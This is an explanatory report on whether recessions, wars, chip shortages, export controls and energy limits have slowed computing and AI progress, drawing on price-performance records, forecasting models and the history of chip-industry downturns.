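# How recessions, wars, shortages, export controls and energy limits have changed the pace of computing and AI

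## What counts as an outside shock, and how can it change the pace of progress?

Computers have become cheaper and more powerful at a roughly exponential rate since the 1960s. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then at the chip company Fairchild Semiconductor, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year. Ten years later he slowed the forecast to a doubling about every two years. Versions of this forecast are known as Moore's law. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, has grown even faster. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that it has risen about fivefold a year for the leading language models since 2020.

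Forecasts of AI usually extend curves like these. Recessions, wars, energy crises, factory disasters and trade disputes happened during the same decades, and more will happen in the coming ones. Anyone who extends the curves into the 2030s needs to know whether such events changed the pace of progress, by how much, and for how long.

### Outside and inside causes

An exogenous shock to computing is a sudden change in conditions whose cause lies outside computing and AI, such as a flood, a war or a recession that began in the housing market. The term comes from economics, where it has a stricter meaning. *Macroeconomic Shocks and Their Propagation* (Ramey, 2016) sets three conditions. A shock must not be a reaction to present or past values of the other variables in the model. It must be uncorrelated with other shocks, because otherwise researchers cannot separate their effects. It must also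 be either an unexpected change or news about a future change.

The Texas power failure of February 2021 comes close to meeting all three. It shut Samsung, NXP and Infineon chip factories for several weeks and cost Samsung alone more than $270 million, according to *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021). The chipmakers did nothing to cause it. But it happened during a worldwide chip shortage, so even here the damage it caused is hard to separate from the effects of the shortage.

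Whether a shock counts as outside depends on where one draws the boundary. In Ramey's example of a war, an economist treats the geopolitical event behind the war as the original shock, and the changes in government spending and interest rates as responses to it. A political scientist might see that event as a response to something earlier. For a history of computing, the boundary goes around computing and AI, so physical limits on transistor size are inside it. So is the 2025–26 shortage of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers. *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (Herbst, 2026) reported that the shortage arose as AI servers and other business buyers took most of the output. A crash that began with overpriced AI companies would also have an inside cause, even if it later looked like any other recession.

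Most real cases involve more than one kind of shock. Zhang, Giambertoni and colleagues (2026) examined the last two American recessions in *A Typology of Economic Shocks and Applications for Macroeconomic Analysis* and concluded that several kinds of shock usually act together, including unexpected government responses. The chip shortage of 2021 was also mixed. SIA (2021), the American chipmakers' trade association, described both pandemic disruption and fast-rising demand for digital goods, and added that the industry had raised its output to a record. Broken supply chains clearly don't fully explain a shortage that occurred during record output.

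Export controls on AI chips are only partly an outside shock to the field as a whole. Governments impose them for security reasons, but they do so because AI has become important, which is partly a result of the field's own progress. For a laboratory in a targeted country, the controls are entirely external.

### From money to capability

Few shocks affect AI capability directly. Most affect an earlier step in the chain that leads to it. Money pays for fabs, the factories that make chips. The chips go into data centres and become installed compute, which researchers use for the experiments and training runs that produce better models. Each step adds a delay, and most have some buffer against disruption.

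Fabs are the slowest part of the supply chain to respond to a shock. VerWey found that the roughly 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020 took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to the start of production. Permits and planning typically bring the total to two to four years. A chipmaker that cancels a fab in a recession therefore loses hardly any output that year, but it loses output years later, perhaps in the middle of the next boom. The same delay means that when chips run short, the industry can raise output quickly only by running its existing fabs closer to their limit, as SIA's *Increasing Chip Production* (2022) explains.

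Seen from an AI lab, the delay depends on how much compute the lab wants. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives these estimates:

| What the lab needs | Rough investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | about zero |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
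| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Customers can keep receiving chips for a while after a factory stops taking in new silicon, because making a chip takes from about 12 weeks to more than six months, according to ECIA, a trade body for electronic components. Inventories extend this period, but their size varies enormously. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* reported 31 weeks of memory stock in early 2023, during a glut, but by late 2025 the industry was short of memory. The same factory fire might therefore have had almost no effect on customers in early 2023 but caused severe disruption in late 2025.

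After chips are shipped, they still have to be installed. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), sellers had shipped AI computing power equal to about 20 million Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, by the end of 2025. If installation takes three months, the equivalent of about 16 million H100s was running by then. If it takes six months, the figure was about 12 million.

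Machines already running are probably the best protection against a shock to new supply, because the shock doesn't remove them. Epoch AI finds that older generations of Nvidia's AI chips fall below half of the total computing power of Nvidia's AI chips only about four years after their introduction. The five best-equipped developers together probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so they could keep growing for a few years by outbidding everyone else for existing machines. But growth in the world's total stock depends on new chips. The stock tripled in 2025, so about two thirds of it was less than a year old. Without new chips, it would stop growing at once.

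The last links, from compute to experiments and from experiments to capability, are the least certain. Better algorithms give the same capability for less compute, which could help make up for missing chips, but researchers need chips to develop them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that labs often use much of their compute for experiments, and *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concludes that restricting compute may therefore slow algorithmic progress too.

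Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turn this into a model. Their measure of capability is the time horizon, *Y*: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI model completes half the time. It depends on training compute *C* and the efficiency of algorithms *A*, multiplied together:

*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

Algorithms in turn improve with the compute that goes into experiments, *E*:

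d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

Here β reflects how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out, and λ reflects how much extra experiments help. The growth rate of *A* eventually settles at λ/β times the growth rate of *E*. Once it does, if training and experiments keep fixed shares of a lab's compute and *F* is a power law, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to that of compute, so halving one halves the other. This adjustment takes months in the model, and real labs need additional time to train and release an AI system.

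As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two open families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, where the methods stay nearly the same and only the compute varies. A single straight line on a logarithmic scale fitted well over about four orders of magnitude, with some flattening at the top, though they do not regard this as decisive. The larger weakness is the assumption that compute, not research labour, limits progress. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tested how easily labour can replace compute and got opposite answers from two versions of its economic model. In the baseline, labour substitutes well for compute, so human or AI researchers could absorb much of a chip shock. In the version where progress requires experiments at the scale of the largest models, labour hardly substitutes at all, and researchers could absorb almost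 none of the shock.

### What to measure

A shock travels along the chain, so its apparent size depends on where it is measured. Chip sales react early and are well recorded, but they measure only revenue. Firms' capital spending on fabs, tools and data centres is a better guide to output some years ahead. Node timing, the number of years between one generation of manufacturing technology and the next, most closely tracks technical progress in chips. Price-performance is the amount of computation or storage that one inflation-adjusted dollar buys. Training compute most closely tracks AI capability, but it has a short history.

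Revenue can fall while progress continues. If the price of a unit of computing drops by 40% and customers buy 50% more units, revenue falls by 10%. Revenue can also rise while memory becomes more expensive. Herbst reports that the memory seller Team Group had record revenue in the third quarter of 2026, while the contract price of a standard memory chip rose more than fivefold in a year. Even in a bad market, chip technology can keep to its schedule. Flamm (2004) recounts in *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends* that the 130-nanometre node arrived in 2001, during the dot-com slump, just two years after the previous node, although the industry's roadmap had called for a return to a slower cycle.

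Price-performance also needs careful interpretation, because a few years of unusual prices are weak evidence that a shock changed the underlying technology. Flamm calculates how quickly technology alone should lower the cost of a chip component. Each new node shrinks the features on a chip by about 30% in each direction, which halves the area per component. If the cost per area of silicon stays constant, the cost of a component falls by 21% a year with a new node every three years, and by 29% a year with one every two years. Better chip design can raise the second figure to about 41%. Actual DRAM prices, adjusted for quality, fell by 12% a year from 1991 to 1995 and by 64% a year from 1995 to 1998. Changes in manufacturing technology cannot explain a swing of that size, and Flamm attributes a good part of the later drop to temporary factors such as demand and competition.

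A recession can cut chip sales without shrinking the stock of computing power that researchers use. That stock was 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which sellers had added about 13 million during the year. If a severe recession had then cut the next year's sales to half that amount, the stock would still have grown by a third, to almost 27 million. Nobody would have lost computing power, but growth would have fallen far below the trend, since another tripling would have taken the stock to 60 million.

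### How a trend can respond

The mildest outcome is a temporary dip followed by catch-up. Growth slows while buyers postpone orders or a factory is closed, then runs faster than the old trend until the lost ground is recovered. Only milestones due before then arrive late. This is plausible where a shock delays purchases but leaves knowledge intact.

In a level shift, growth returns to its old rate, but progress doesn't return to its old path, so every later milestone moves by the same amount of time. In the random-walk model of technology costs, every shock is a level shift because each year's surprise changes the cost level permanently.

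A slope change is worse, because the rate stays lower and the gap keeps widening. Epoch AI's work on lead times describes a slowdown of this kind, though with an internal cause. If every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times, a trillion-dollar computing cluster expected around 2030 on the current trend would arrive around 2035 instead, and larger clusters would be delayed further. A lasting rise in the cost of energy or capital could have the same effect. These three patterns look much alike in the first year or two, when forecasters most want to tell them apart.

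A shock can also change the direction of research. Labs that cannot get more chips have reason to look for methods that need fewer, and wartime funders will favour some machines over others. Training compute might stall while algorithms improve faster than before, so whether progress appears to have slowed depends on which of the two is measured.

Shocks do not always slow progress. In 1987 a Pentagon advisory board warned that the decline of American chipmakers might endanger national security, and the Defense Department later paid half of the $200 million annual budget of Sematech, an industry research consortium. In the early 1990s Sematech set a goal of shortening the time between nodes, and later in the decade the interval fell from three years to two. Flamm doubts that Sematech did this alone, since competition from Korea and Taiwan was also pushing chipmakers to move faster. The case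 is only partly an outside shock, because the military money came from outside the industry but the competition came from within it.

### From lost doublings to delay

For a quantity that grows exponentially, a simple rule converts a loss into time:

delay = lost doublings × doubling time

The number of lost doublings is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the trend value to the actual value. If a shock permanently halves a quantity that doubles every year, and growth then resumes at the old rate, the quantity has lost one doubling and reaches every later milestone one year late.

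If the same quantity grows at half speed for three years, it completes 1.5 doublings instead of three, which puts it 1.5 years behind. Milestones reached during the slow period are delayed less. The first doubling, for example, takes two years and so comes one year late. If the slow pace never ends, the tenth doubling comes ten years late.

Faster growth shortens the delay caused by a one-time loss, but not the delay caused by a period of slower growth. Halving a quantity that doubles every two years sets it back two years. Training compute grows fivefold a year, so it doubles in about five months, and halving it sets it back only that long. Three years of growth at half speed would delay either one by 1.5 years. For fast-growing quantities, the length of a disruption therefore matters more than its depth at any one moment. In the imagined recession in chip sales, a stock of 27 million instead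 of 60 million is less than half the trend value, but the delay is only about nine months because the trend triples every year.

Measuring a shock's effect requires a trend to compare with, and a poor choice of trend can make it look as if a shock occurred when none did. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of newly sold AI chips grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and about 2.5-fold a year from 2024. The 2023 figure probably reflects a one-time surge after the release of ChatGPT, so using it as the baseline would make the following years look like a severe slowdown.

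The rule also measures gains, with the sign reversed. When the interval between nodes fell from three years to two, chipmakers reached three nodes rather than two in six years. The third node came in year six instead of year nine, three years early.

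## Do long records of computing costs show depressions, wars and recessions?

A well-known chart seems to show that outside shocks hardly matter to computing. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, plotted how much computation a constant dollar has bought since the 1890s, and Steve Jurvetson, a venture capitalist, has extended the chart to recent AI chips. In Jurvetson's version, computation per dollar rises ten billion billion times over about 125 years, which is 63 doublings, or one every two years on average. He concludes that the Great Depression, the world wars and various recessions made no meaningful difference to the long-run trend. His claim is only about computation per dollar, and he accepts that computer companies' sales and profits swung wildly.

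### Two versions of the past

Each point on the chart was hand-picked as the best price-performance of its day. The early points are single machines, including a tabulator from the 1890 US census, a wartime codebreaking machine and a computer that forecast an Eisenhower election victory. Later points are commercial processors, then graphics processors (GPUs), and most recently chips designed for AI. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. Kurzweil found that the line curves slightly upwards, with the doubling time falling from about two years over most of the record to about one year in recent decades.

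The early years look very different in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), by the Yale economist William Nordhaus. He used 253 devices for which he could find basic data on price and performance, rather than only the best of each period. His unit of computing power is the speed of a person who, with pencil and paper, adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds. For early calculators he mostly used addition time, and for later computers he linked a series of increasingly demanding benchmark tests. Errors could build up across the linked tests, so he checked the index by having a Dell personal computer do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. The result was within about 15% of the index.

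By Nordhaus's measure, the real cost of computation fell by a factor of seven trillion between 1850 and 2006, but nearly all of the fall came after the early 1940s. Before 1945 the cost fell by about 0.6% a year, which is too little to distinguish from zero. In the following decade it fell by 36% a year. The change most likely came in 1944, though neighbouring years fit the data almost as well. The decline therefore sped up sharply around a world war, but the timing alone doesn't show that the war was the cause.

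Nordhaus also found that costs fell more slowly from 1975 to 1985, by 19% a year, compared with 30% in the decade before and 52% in the decade after. Those years included an oil crisis and deep recessions, so they are perhaps the period in the series most likely to show the effects of outside shocks. But he could not determine the timing or the cause, and a second method put the slowdown in the 1960s and 1970s. Part of the slowdown may reflect a change in the mix of machines in his data. The median machine had half as much memory in the 1980s as in the 1970s, presumably because small personal computers had joined the mainframes. Chip manufacturing seems to have kept a steady pace, with new nodes arriving roughly every three years from the 1970s to the mid-1990s, according to Flamm (2021) in *Measuring Moore's Law*.

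### Slowdowns in this century

The two-year node cycle that began in the 1990s ended in 2014. According to Flamm, chipmakers also lost the savings they had gained by periodically moving to larger silicon wafers, which cut the cost of processing each unit of area. They last made such a move around 2002, to 300-millimetre wafers. Intel had expected to use 450-millimetre wafers for the node it adopted in 2012, but the industry had not introduced them by 2020. Flamm finds that quality-adjusted prices of memory, contract-made chips and Intel processors fell much more slowly in the decade or so before he wrote. Another study found that Intel's prices kept falling as fast as ever, but he thinks this is most likely an error caused by variables missing from its model.

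Grace (2017), writing for AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, reached a similar view using different data. Over the previous couple of decades, the price of computing had fallen tenfold about every four years. By the two best measures she could find, a tenfold fall was now taking about twelve years. She called this finding tentative because her sources conflicted with each other and with older records.

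Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, a working paper from Cambridge's Bennett Institute, extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022. They matched benchmark scores for CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers, with chip prices. Costs fell more slowly after 2005 and more slowly still after 2015, when they fell by an average of only 3% a year. That average depends heavily on one of the four benchmarks, on which costs rose by about 15% a year. On the other three, costs fell by an average of about 9% a year. GPU costs fell faster than CPU costs in both periods, though their decline also slowed after 2015.

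Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found quicker progress in AI chips. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, they examined 102 Nvidia chips released between 2007 and 2025. Performance per dollar rose by 41% a year for 16-bit arithmetic, which is common in AI, and by 31% a year for 32-bit arithmetic. Some of the 16-bit gain was a one-time jump from circuits that Nvidia added in 2016 and 2017, which raised performance roughly tenfold. Per dollar, memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can move data to and from its main memory) rose by only about 8% a year, so AI tasks that depend on moving data have become cheaper much more slowly.

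Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* tracks the AI chips that buyers purchased. The average dollar spent on these chips bought 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, with a plausible range of 36% to 66%. The increase was 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly 100% a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

The table converts these results to a common form, the percentage by which the cost of a unit of computing fell each year.

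| Source | What it covers | Period | Fall in cost per year | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | Calculators and computers | 1850–1945 | under 1% | over a century |
| Nordhaus | Computers | 1945–55 | 36% | 1.5 years |
| Nordhaus | Computers | 1955–65 | 35% | 1.6 years |
| Nordhaus | Computers | 1965–75 | 30% | 1.9 years |
| Nordhaus | Computers | 1975–85 | 19% | 3.2 years |
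| Nordhaus | Computers | 1985–95 | 52% | 0.9 years |
| Nordhaus | Computers | 1995–2006 | 46% | 1.1 years |
| Coyle and Hampton | CPUs | 2000–05 | 36% | 1.5 years |
| Coyle and Hampton | CPUs | 2005–15 | 19% | 3.4 years |
| Coyle and Hampton | CPUs | 2015–22 | 3% | 21 years |
| Coyle and Hampton | GPUs | 2006–15 | 28% | 2.1 years |
| Coyle and Hampton | GPUs | 2015–22 | 17% | 3.7 years |
| Grace | CPUs and GPUs | years before 2017 | 17% | 3.6 years |
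| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, without adjusting for inflation | 2007–25 | 24–29% | 2.0–2.5 years |
| Epoch AI | AI chips sold | 2023–25 | 33% | 1.7 years |

Comparing rates across sources is riskier than comparing them within one source. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* gives a doubling time of 2.3 years for a long record of CPUs that AI Impacts compiled, while the computing costs in Nordhaus's record halved about once a year after 1985. A gap that large between two ways of measuring could easily hide the effect of a recession.

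The slowdowns after 2000 have good technical explanations. Until about 2004, chipmakers could double the number of transistors on a chip without increasing its power use, which is called Dennard scaling. When this ended, heat stopped clock speeds from rising, and designers had to rely on putting several processors on each chip. Later, new nodes began to arrive more slowly. Coyle and Hampton think the pandemic and the chip shortage may have worsened the slowdown after 2015, but it began before either of them. For the 2008–09 recession, Staniford's *Did the Great Recession Slow Moore's Law?* (2010) found no slowdown in the improvement of the fastest two-processor servers.

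Spurts and plateaus are normal even without a shock. The flat period that Epoch AI found lasted well over a year, while spending on AI chips was booming. If a recession had begun in 2023, many people would probably have blamed it for the plateau.

### What a century-long chart can miss

A two-year delay is almost invisible on a chart that covers 19 powers of ten. If price-performance doubles every two years, the delay lowers the line by about 3 millimetres on a chart 20 centimetres tall. Grace suggests that people can draw convincing long-run charts even if each point is accurate only to within a factor of a thousand, because the whole trend covers a much larger range. At the same doubling rate, a factor of a thousand is 20 years of progress.

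The data are weakest for the period that includes the Depression and both world wars. Nordhaus and a colleague found performance data on 32 technologies from before 1940, but Nordhaus considers the price and performance figures reasonably reliable for only 12. Estimates for early machines differ by as much as a factor of three. One of the first points on Jurvetson's chart, just before 1900, is the Analytical Engine, which Charles Babbage designed in the 1830s and nobody built in his lifetime.

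Nordhaus's statistics can't settle the matter either. His regression fits a single straight line to everything before 1945, so it would miss any dip during the First World War or the 1930s. After 1945 it allows the slope to change once a decade, which averages a two-year recession with eight other years. Coyle and Hampton likewise chose their breakpoints, 2005 and 2015, in advance. These methods are good at finding lasting changes of pace but can easily miss short interruptions.

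Charting only the best machines can also hide the effects of a depression. If the Depression led a company to cancel a machine that would have beaten everything else on the market, the chart would have no point for that machine, and a line through the neighbouring points would cover the gap. Wartime machines are hard to place on the chart because a codebreaking machine that a government builds for its own use has no market price.

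The good data also cover only some kinds of shock. No major war has struck the main chipmaking countries since engineers invented the integrated circuit around 1960, so the smooth record of the chip era is no evidence about what would happen if a war closed the fabs of Taiwan or South Korea.

The charts would, however, show a lasting cut in the rate of progress. If the doubling time rose from two years to four and stayed there for 30 years, price-performance would end up about 180 times below trend, a gap of more than two centimetres on the same 20-centimetre chart. No outside shock since 1945 has clearly had an effect like that. The long record is therefore good evidence against large slope changes, but it can't rule out level shifts of a year or two.

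### Do shocks fade or stay?

A better way to look for small, lasting delays is to ask how technology costs usually behave after a surprise. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, compare two models. Both use the logarithm of cost, *y*, and a constant trend, *μ*, which is negative when a technology is getting cheaper. In the simpler model, cost scatters around a fixed line:

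*y*(*t*) = *y*(0) + *μt* + *e*(*t*)

Here *e*(*t*) is the surprise in year *t*. It affects that year only, and the next year's cost is expected to be back on the line. The alternative is a random walk with drift, in which each year starts from wherever the last one ended:

*y*(*t*) = *y*(*t* − 1) + *μ* + *n*(*t*)

Applying this rule year after year gives

*y*(*t*) = *y*(0) + *μt* + *n*(1) + *n*(2) + … + *n*(*t*)

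Every past surprise is still in the sum, so none of them fades.

Suppose a unit of computing costs $100 and *μ* is −0.5, so that the cost normally falls by 39% a year. It should cost $61 after one year and $37 after two. A shock in the first year leaves it at $91, which is 50% above trend. In the fixed-line model, the expected cost after two years is still $37, so full catch-up requires a 60% fall in the second year. In the random walk, the cost falls by the usual 39%, to $55, and reaches every later milestone about ten months late.

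Farmer and Lafond prefer the random walk, mainly because it forecasts better. Most of their data series are too short for standard statistical tests to distinguish the two models directly. They started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs were clearly falling, including transistors, DRAM and hard drives. They estimated the trend at many past dates, each time from the previous five yearly changes, and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with actual costs.

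If surprises accumulate, errors should grow with the length of the forecast even when the trend itself is known perfectly. The random-walk model gives an expected squared error of

*K*² × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

where *K* is the typical size of a yearly surprise, *τ* is the number of years ahead, and *m* is the number of past changes used to estimate the trend. The *τ* term comes from new shocks piling up. The *τ*²/*m* term comes from having estimated the trend slightly wrong, an error that gets worse every year. The real errors grew with time in about this way, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as predicted.

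To explain the difference, Farmer and Lafond let part of each surprise carry over into the following year:

*y*(*t*) − *y*(*t* − 1) = *μ* + *v*(*t*) + *θv*(*t* − 1)

Here *v*(*t*) is the new surprise and *θ* is the share of it that arrives again a year later. A *θ* of 0.63 fitted the errors well, and the data strongly rejected a value of zero. Under this equation, a single shock ends up at 1 + *θ* times its first size. The delay in the example above would therefore grow from ten months to about 16, rather than shrink as computing caught up.

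The figure of 0.63 is probably too high for computing. Separate estimates of *θ* are 0.19 for transistors, 0.14 for DRAM and −0.15 for hard drives, which would mean that shocks grow slightly for transistors and DRAM and partly fade for hard drives. Such estimates are unreliable for short series. Some of the apparent carry-over may also come from using yearly averages, which can make a shock late in one year look like two shocks. But none of the three values is close to −1, which would mean that a shock disappeared completely.

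In the model, a typical surprise in transistor costs equaled about half a year of progress, since *K* is 0.24 and costs fell at a logarithmic rate of 0.50 a year. For DRAM it equaled ten months. A ten-year forecast that uses all the available data, with *θ* at 0.63, has a typical error of 2.3 years of progress for transistors and about four years for DRAM. An outside shock that delays chips by six months is therefore no bigger than an ordinary surprise, which may be another reason such shocks are hard to find in the record.

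Farmer and Lafond see several clear structural breaks, or changes in the trend itself, in their data. They do not model these breaks separately, but their forecast errors include the effects. They conclude that breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. They also find some evidence that progress was slower than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years, though fewer technologies had enough data to test this.

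That conclusion applies more to technologies in general than to computing, because most of the 53 technologies are chemicals and only four are electronic hardware. Many of the chemical series come from a book published in 1972, so they end before the first oil crisis. The test therefore includes fewer large outside shocks than one would expect from its size.

In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) used data on 51 products to test the idea that costs fall with experience, measured by total units ever produced. Here too, the evidence generally favoured a model in which surprises accumulate, though they did not test this rigorously. If experience drives costs, a recession that cuts output also slows the fall in costs, and costs return to their earlier path only if the industry later makes up the missing production. If costs fall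 with time instead, a cut in output doesn't slow them. The two ideas give nearly the same forecasts when production grows smoothly, as it did for most of these products, so data from calm years can't show which is right.

A forecaster who knows only that computing costs are 20% above trend should therefore expect them to fall at the old rate from that higher level, not to return to the old trend. Knowing the cause can justify a different forecast. If a fire closes a DRAM factory and memory prices double, they will probably fall again when it reopens, because the technology for making cheap memory still exists. But if a shock delays the next node by a year, engineers would have to work faster than before to make up the lost year, and the cost record contains no evidence that they usually do.

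## What do recessions do to chip investment and chip progress?

Records of computing costs are too coarse to show whether a recession delays progress by a year or so. The chip industry's own accounts are more detailed and show large swings. TechInsights' *Cyclical History of the Semiconductor Industry* (2026) counts 14 downturns since the market for integrated circuits emerged in 1963, or one every 4.4 years. In the average downturn, chip sales fell by 8% and sales of chipmaking equipment by 20%. If each downturn set the technology back by even six months, the industry would lose more than a year of progress every decade.

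### How the chip cycle works

A downturn in chip orders usually begins with chipmakers' customers. Suppose a computer maker uses 100 chips a month and keeps two months' supply, or 200 chips, in stock. Its sales then fall by 10%. It now needs 90 chips a month and a stock of 180, so it has 20 chips too many. If it uses up the surplus over two months, it orders only 80 chips in each of them, so a 10% fall in computer sales causes a 20% fall in chip orders. Once the surplus is gone, orders rise to 90 a month, even if computer sales haven't improved.

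When demand falls, chipmakers usually sell what they have rather than store it, and prices collapse. Flamm explained why in the National Research Council's *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004), the record of a symposium of economists and chip executives held soon after the attacks of September 2001. Stored chips quickly lose value because better ones replace them. Cutting production doesn't save much either, since a mid-sized fab cost $1.5 billion to $2 billion at the time and had little resale value. It also slows the learning that makes chips cheaper to produce. Flamm estimated that each doubling of output cut the cost of a chip by about 30%, compared with 10–15% for military aircraft.

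When low prices wipe out profits, chipmakers cut capital spending. They cut it by more than sales have fallen because new fabs mainly serve growth. A company that expected to grow by 17% and now expects no growth doesn't need the extra fabs. Spending also recovers late. Most chipmakers wait for four to six quarters of good results before they raise it much, according to IC Insights' *Semiconductor Industry Capex History and Forecast 1983-2020* (2019). Construction then takes another year or two. By then demand may be far ahead of capacity, or it may already be fading, in which case the new fabs add to the next glut.

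Japan's chipmakers expanded enormously in 1984–85, just before a slump. In December 1987 demand was rising again, but the news report *Japanese rein in chip output* reported that the big producers did not plan to repeat those spending increases. DRAM ran short in 1988, partly because of their caution and partly because a 1986 trade agreement between the United States and Japan affected supply.

Dan Hutcheson, who wrote the TechInsights history, argues that downturns are always triggered by a swing in demand, which does so much damage because capacity takes years to adjust. Many people in the industry blame overbuilding instead, but he finds only a poor correlation between excess spending and the severity of the downturn that follows. He suspects that people remember the cases that fit.

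### Recessions and gluts

Many chip downturns happened without a recession. Dale Jorgenson, a Harvard economist, told a National Research Council symposium that the industry had at least three and possibly four downturns during the American expansion of the 1990s. IC Insights lists six periods between 1983 and 2019 in which the industry's capital spending fell by at least 10% in a year: 1985–86, 1992, 1997–98, 2001–02, 2008–09 and 2012–13. Only two coincided with an American recession.

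Hutcheson sees a closer link to the economy, since world growth slowed before every one of the 14 downturns he counts. But world growth slows every few years, so this pattern is weaker evidence of a link than it seems.

Of the five downturns in the table below, those of 1974–75 and 2008–09 most clearly began outside the industry, with an oil crisis and a banking crash. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Trends in the Semiconductor Industry* describes the 1975 fall as the chip market's first. The slump of 1985–86 came while the American economy was growing, after chipmakers had expanded too fast and computer sales had weakened. The 2022–23 downturn was largely a correction after the pandemic shortage. According to Vaux in *Foundry & IDM Capital Expenditures 4Q2022*, chipmakers caught up with demand, and customers' stockpiles then became a burden. In 2001 a glut coincided with a recession.

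Most of the details on American firms come from the Semiconductor Industry Association's *2025 Factbook* (2025).

| Downturn | Fall in world chip sales | Fall in capital spending | Research spending | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–75 | at least 10% in 1975 | no worldwide figures | no comparable figures | strong growth in sales by the late 1970s |
| 1985–86 | about 13% in 1985 (output) | at least 10% a year | no comparable figures | a rise in capital spending of at least 45% two years later |
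| 2001–02 | about a third in 2001 | about 35% in 2001 (forecast), more in 2002 | US firms: fell less than sales, if at all | about three years for sales; until 2006 for US investment per employee |
| 2008–09 | about 9% in 2009 | at least 10% a year | US firms: roughly steady | 2010 for sales; 2012 for US investment per employee |
| 2022–23 | about 8% in 2023 | about 5% for US firms in 2023 | US firms: roughly steady | 2024 for sales; US capital spending still 2% below its 2022 level in 2024 |

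"Investment per employee" in the table combines research and capital spending, so it can fall while research holds steady.

IC Insights found that after every cut in chip makers' capital spending between 1983 and 2010, spending jumped by at least 45% within two years. A jump of that size doesn't always make up for the cut, since a 45% rise after a 35% cut leaves spending 6% below its starting point. The rebound took longer after the cuts of 2012–13. Spending fell by 1% in 2015, rose by 4% in 2016 and didn't surge until 2017. IC Insights took the delay as a sign that the industry was maturing.

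### The crash of 2001

Worldwide capital spending on chips nearly doubled in 2000, from $25 billion to $48 billion. George Scalise of the Semiconductor Industry Association told the National Research Council symposium that most of the excess had gone into foundries, which make chips designed by other firms. Traditional chipmakers invested about 23% of their sales to support growth of 17% a year, while the foundries had been investing about 100% of theirs.

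Demand then fell as the dot-com boom ended. Chip revenue was down by about 37% in July 2001, and the South China Morning Post (2002) reported the research firm Gartner's estimate that sales for the whole year had fallen by about a third, the industry's worst decline up to then. Customers and distributors had started the year with about $15 billion of excess chips. Traditional chipmakers were still using more than 80% of their capacity when Scalise spoke, but the foundries were using only 30–40%.

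A participant in the National Research Council symposium wondered why the growing variety of chip users hadn't smoothed the cycle. Scalise's figures suggest that one reason is that computers and communications equipment together took 70% of all chips in both 1995 and 2001. Ten percentage points had shifted from computers to communications by 2001, but the dot-com crash hit both.

Scalise expected capital spending to fall to $31 billion in 2001, but the drop looks less damaging next to the boom before it. If spending had grown by a steady 17% a year from its 1999 level, it would have totaled about $63 billion over 2000 and 2001. On Scalise's figures, the total was about $79 billion. This comparison slightly understates the damage, because it starts soon after the cuts of 1997–98 and leaves out a further fall in 2002. Still, most of the spending lost in 2001 was spending that a steadier industry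 wouldn't have made yet.

The 2001 recession had little effect on how fully the newest chip plants were used. Flamm reported that chip lines using eight-inch wafers fell from above 90% of capacity in 1997 to 70–80% in 2001, but plants making the latest generation of chips, with features smaller than 0.2 microns, ran as close to full as they could. New fabs make the most advanced chips at the lowest cost, so older fabs lose orders first when orders are scarce. Chipmakers therefore have good reason to finish the next node during a recession, even when they have far too much capacity overall.

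New nodes were arriving early. The American industry's 1992 roadmap called for features of 0.18 microns in 2001 and 0.12 microns in 2004, according to *International Technology Roadmaps* (Spencer and Seidel, 2004). The 130-nanometre (0.13-micron) node of 2001 came nearly three years ahead of that plan. This is only weak evidence about the crash, because engineers had developed the node during the boom. The nodes that followed are a better test, because firms had to develop them with much less money coming in, and they still arrived on a two-year cycle.

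The move to 300-millimetre wafers is the best evidence that the industry's ups and downs delayed a technical change. A 300-millimetre wafer has 2.25 times the area of the 200-millimetre one it replaced. Earlier moves to larger wafers had needed only one rich company to go first. IBM led the change from four-inch to six-inch wafers, and Intel largely drove the next one. Scalise told the National Research Council symposium that the move to 300 millimetres cost too much for any firm to make alone. Equipment makers relied on the dates in the industry roadmap and developed their tools too early, then bore the cost while chipmakers held back. Scalise attributed the delay partly to the industry's cycles.

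The delay in moving to 300-millimetre wafers began before the 2001 recession, so the recession can't have caused it, though earlier chip downturns may have contributed. The saving from the larger wafers still came, but late. The effect on equipment makers may have lasted longer. They had lost money by moving first, so they had reason to be wary of the next size up, 450 millimetres, which was long delayed.

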